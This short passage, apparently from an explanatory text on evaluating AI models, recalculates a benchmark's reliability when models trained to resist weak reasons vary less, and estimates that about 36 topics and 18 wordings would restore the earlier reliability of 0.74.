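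The reliability figure also needs recalculating, because it depends on how much the tested models differ. Suppose developers all train their next models to resist weak reasons, and the model variance falls from 4 to 1 while the other variances stay the same. The same ten topics and five wordings would then have a reliability of 1/2.44, or 0.41. Getting back to 0.74 with the same ratio of topics to wordings would take about 36 topics and 18 wordings.
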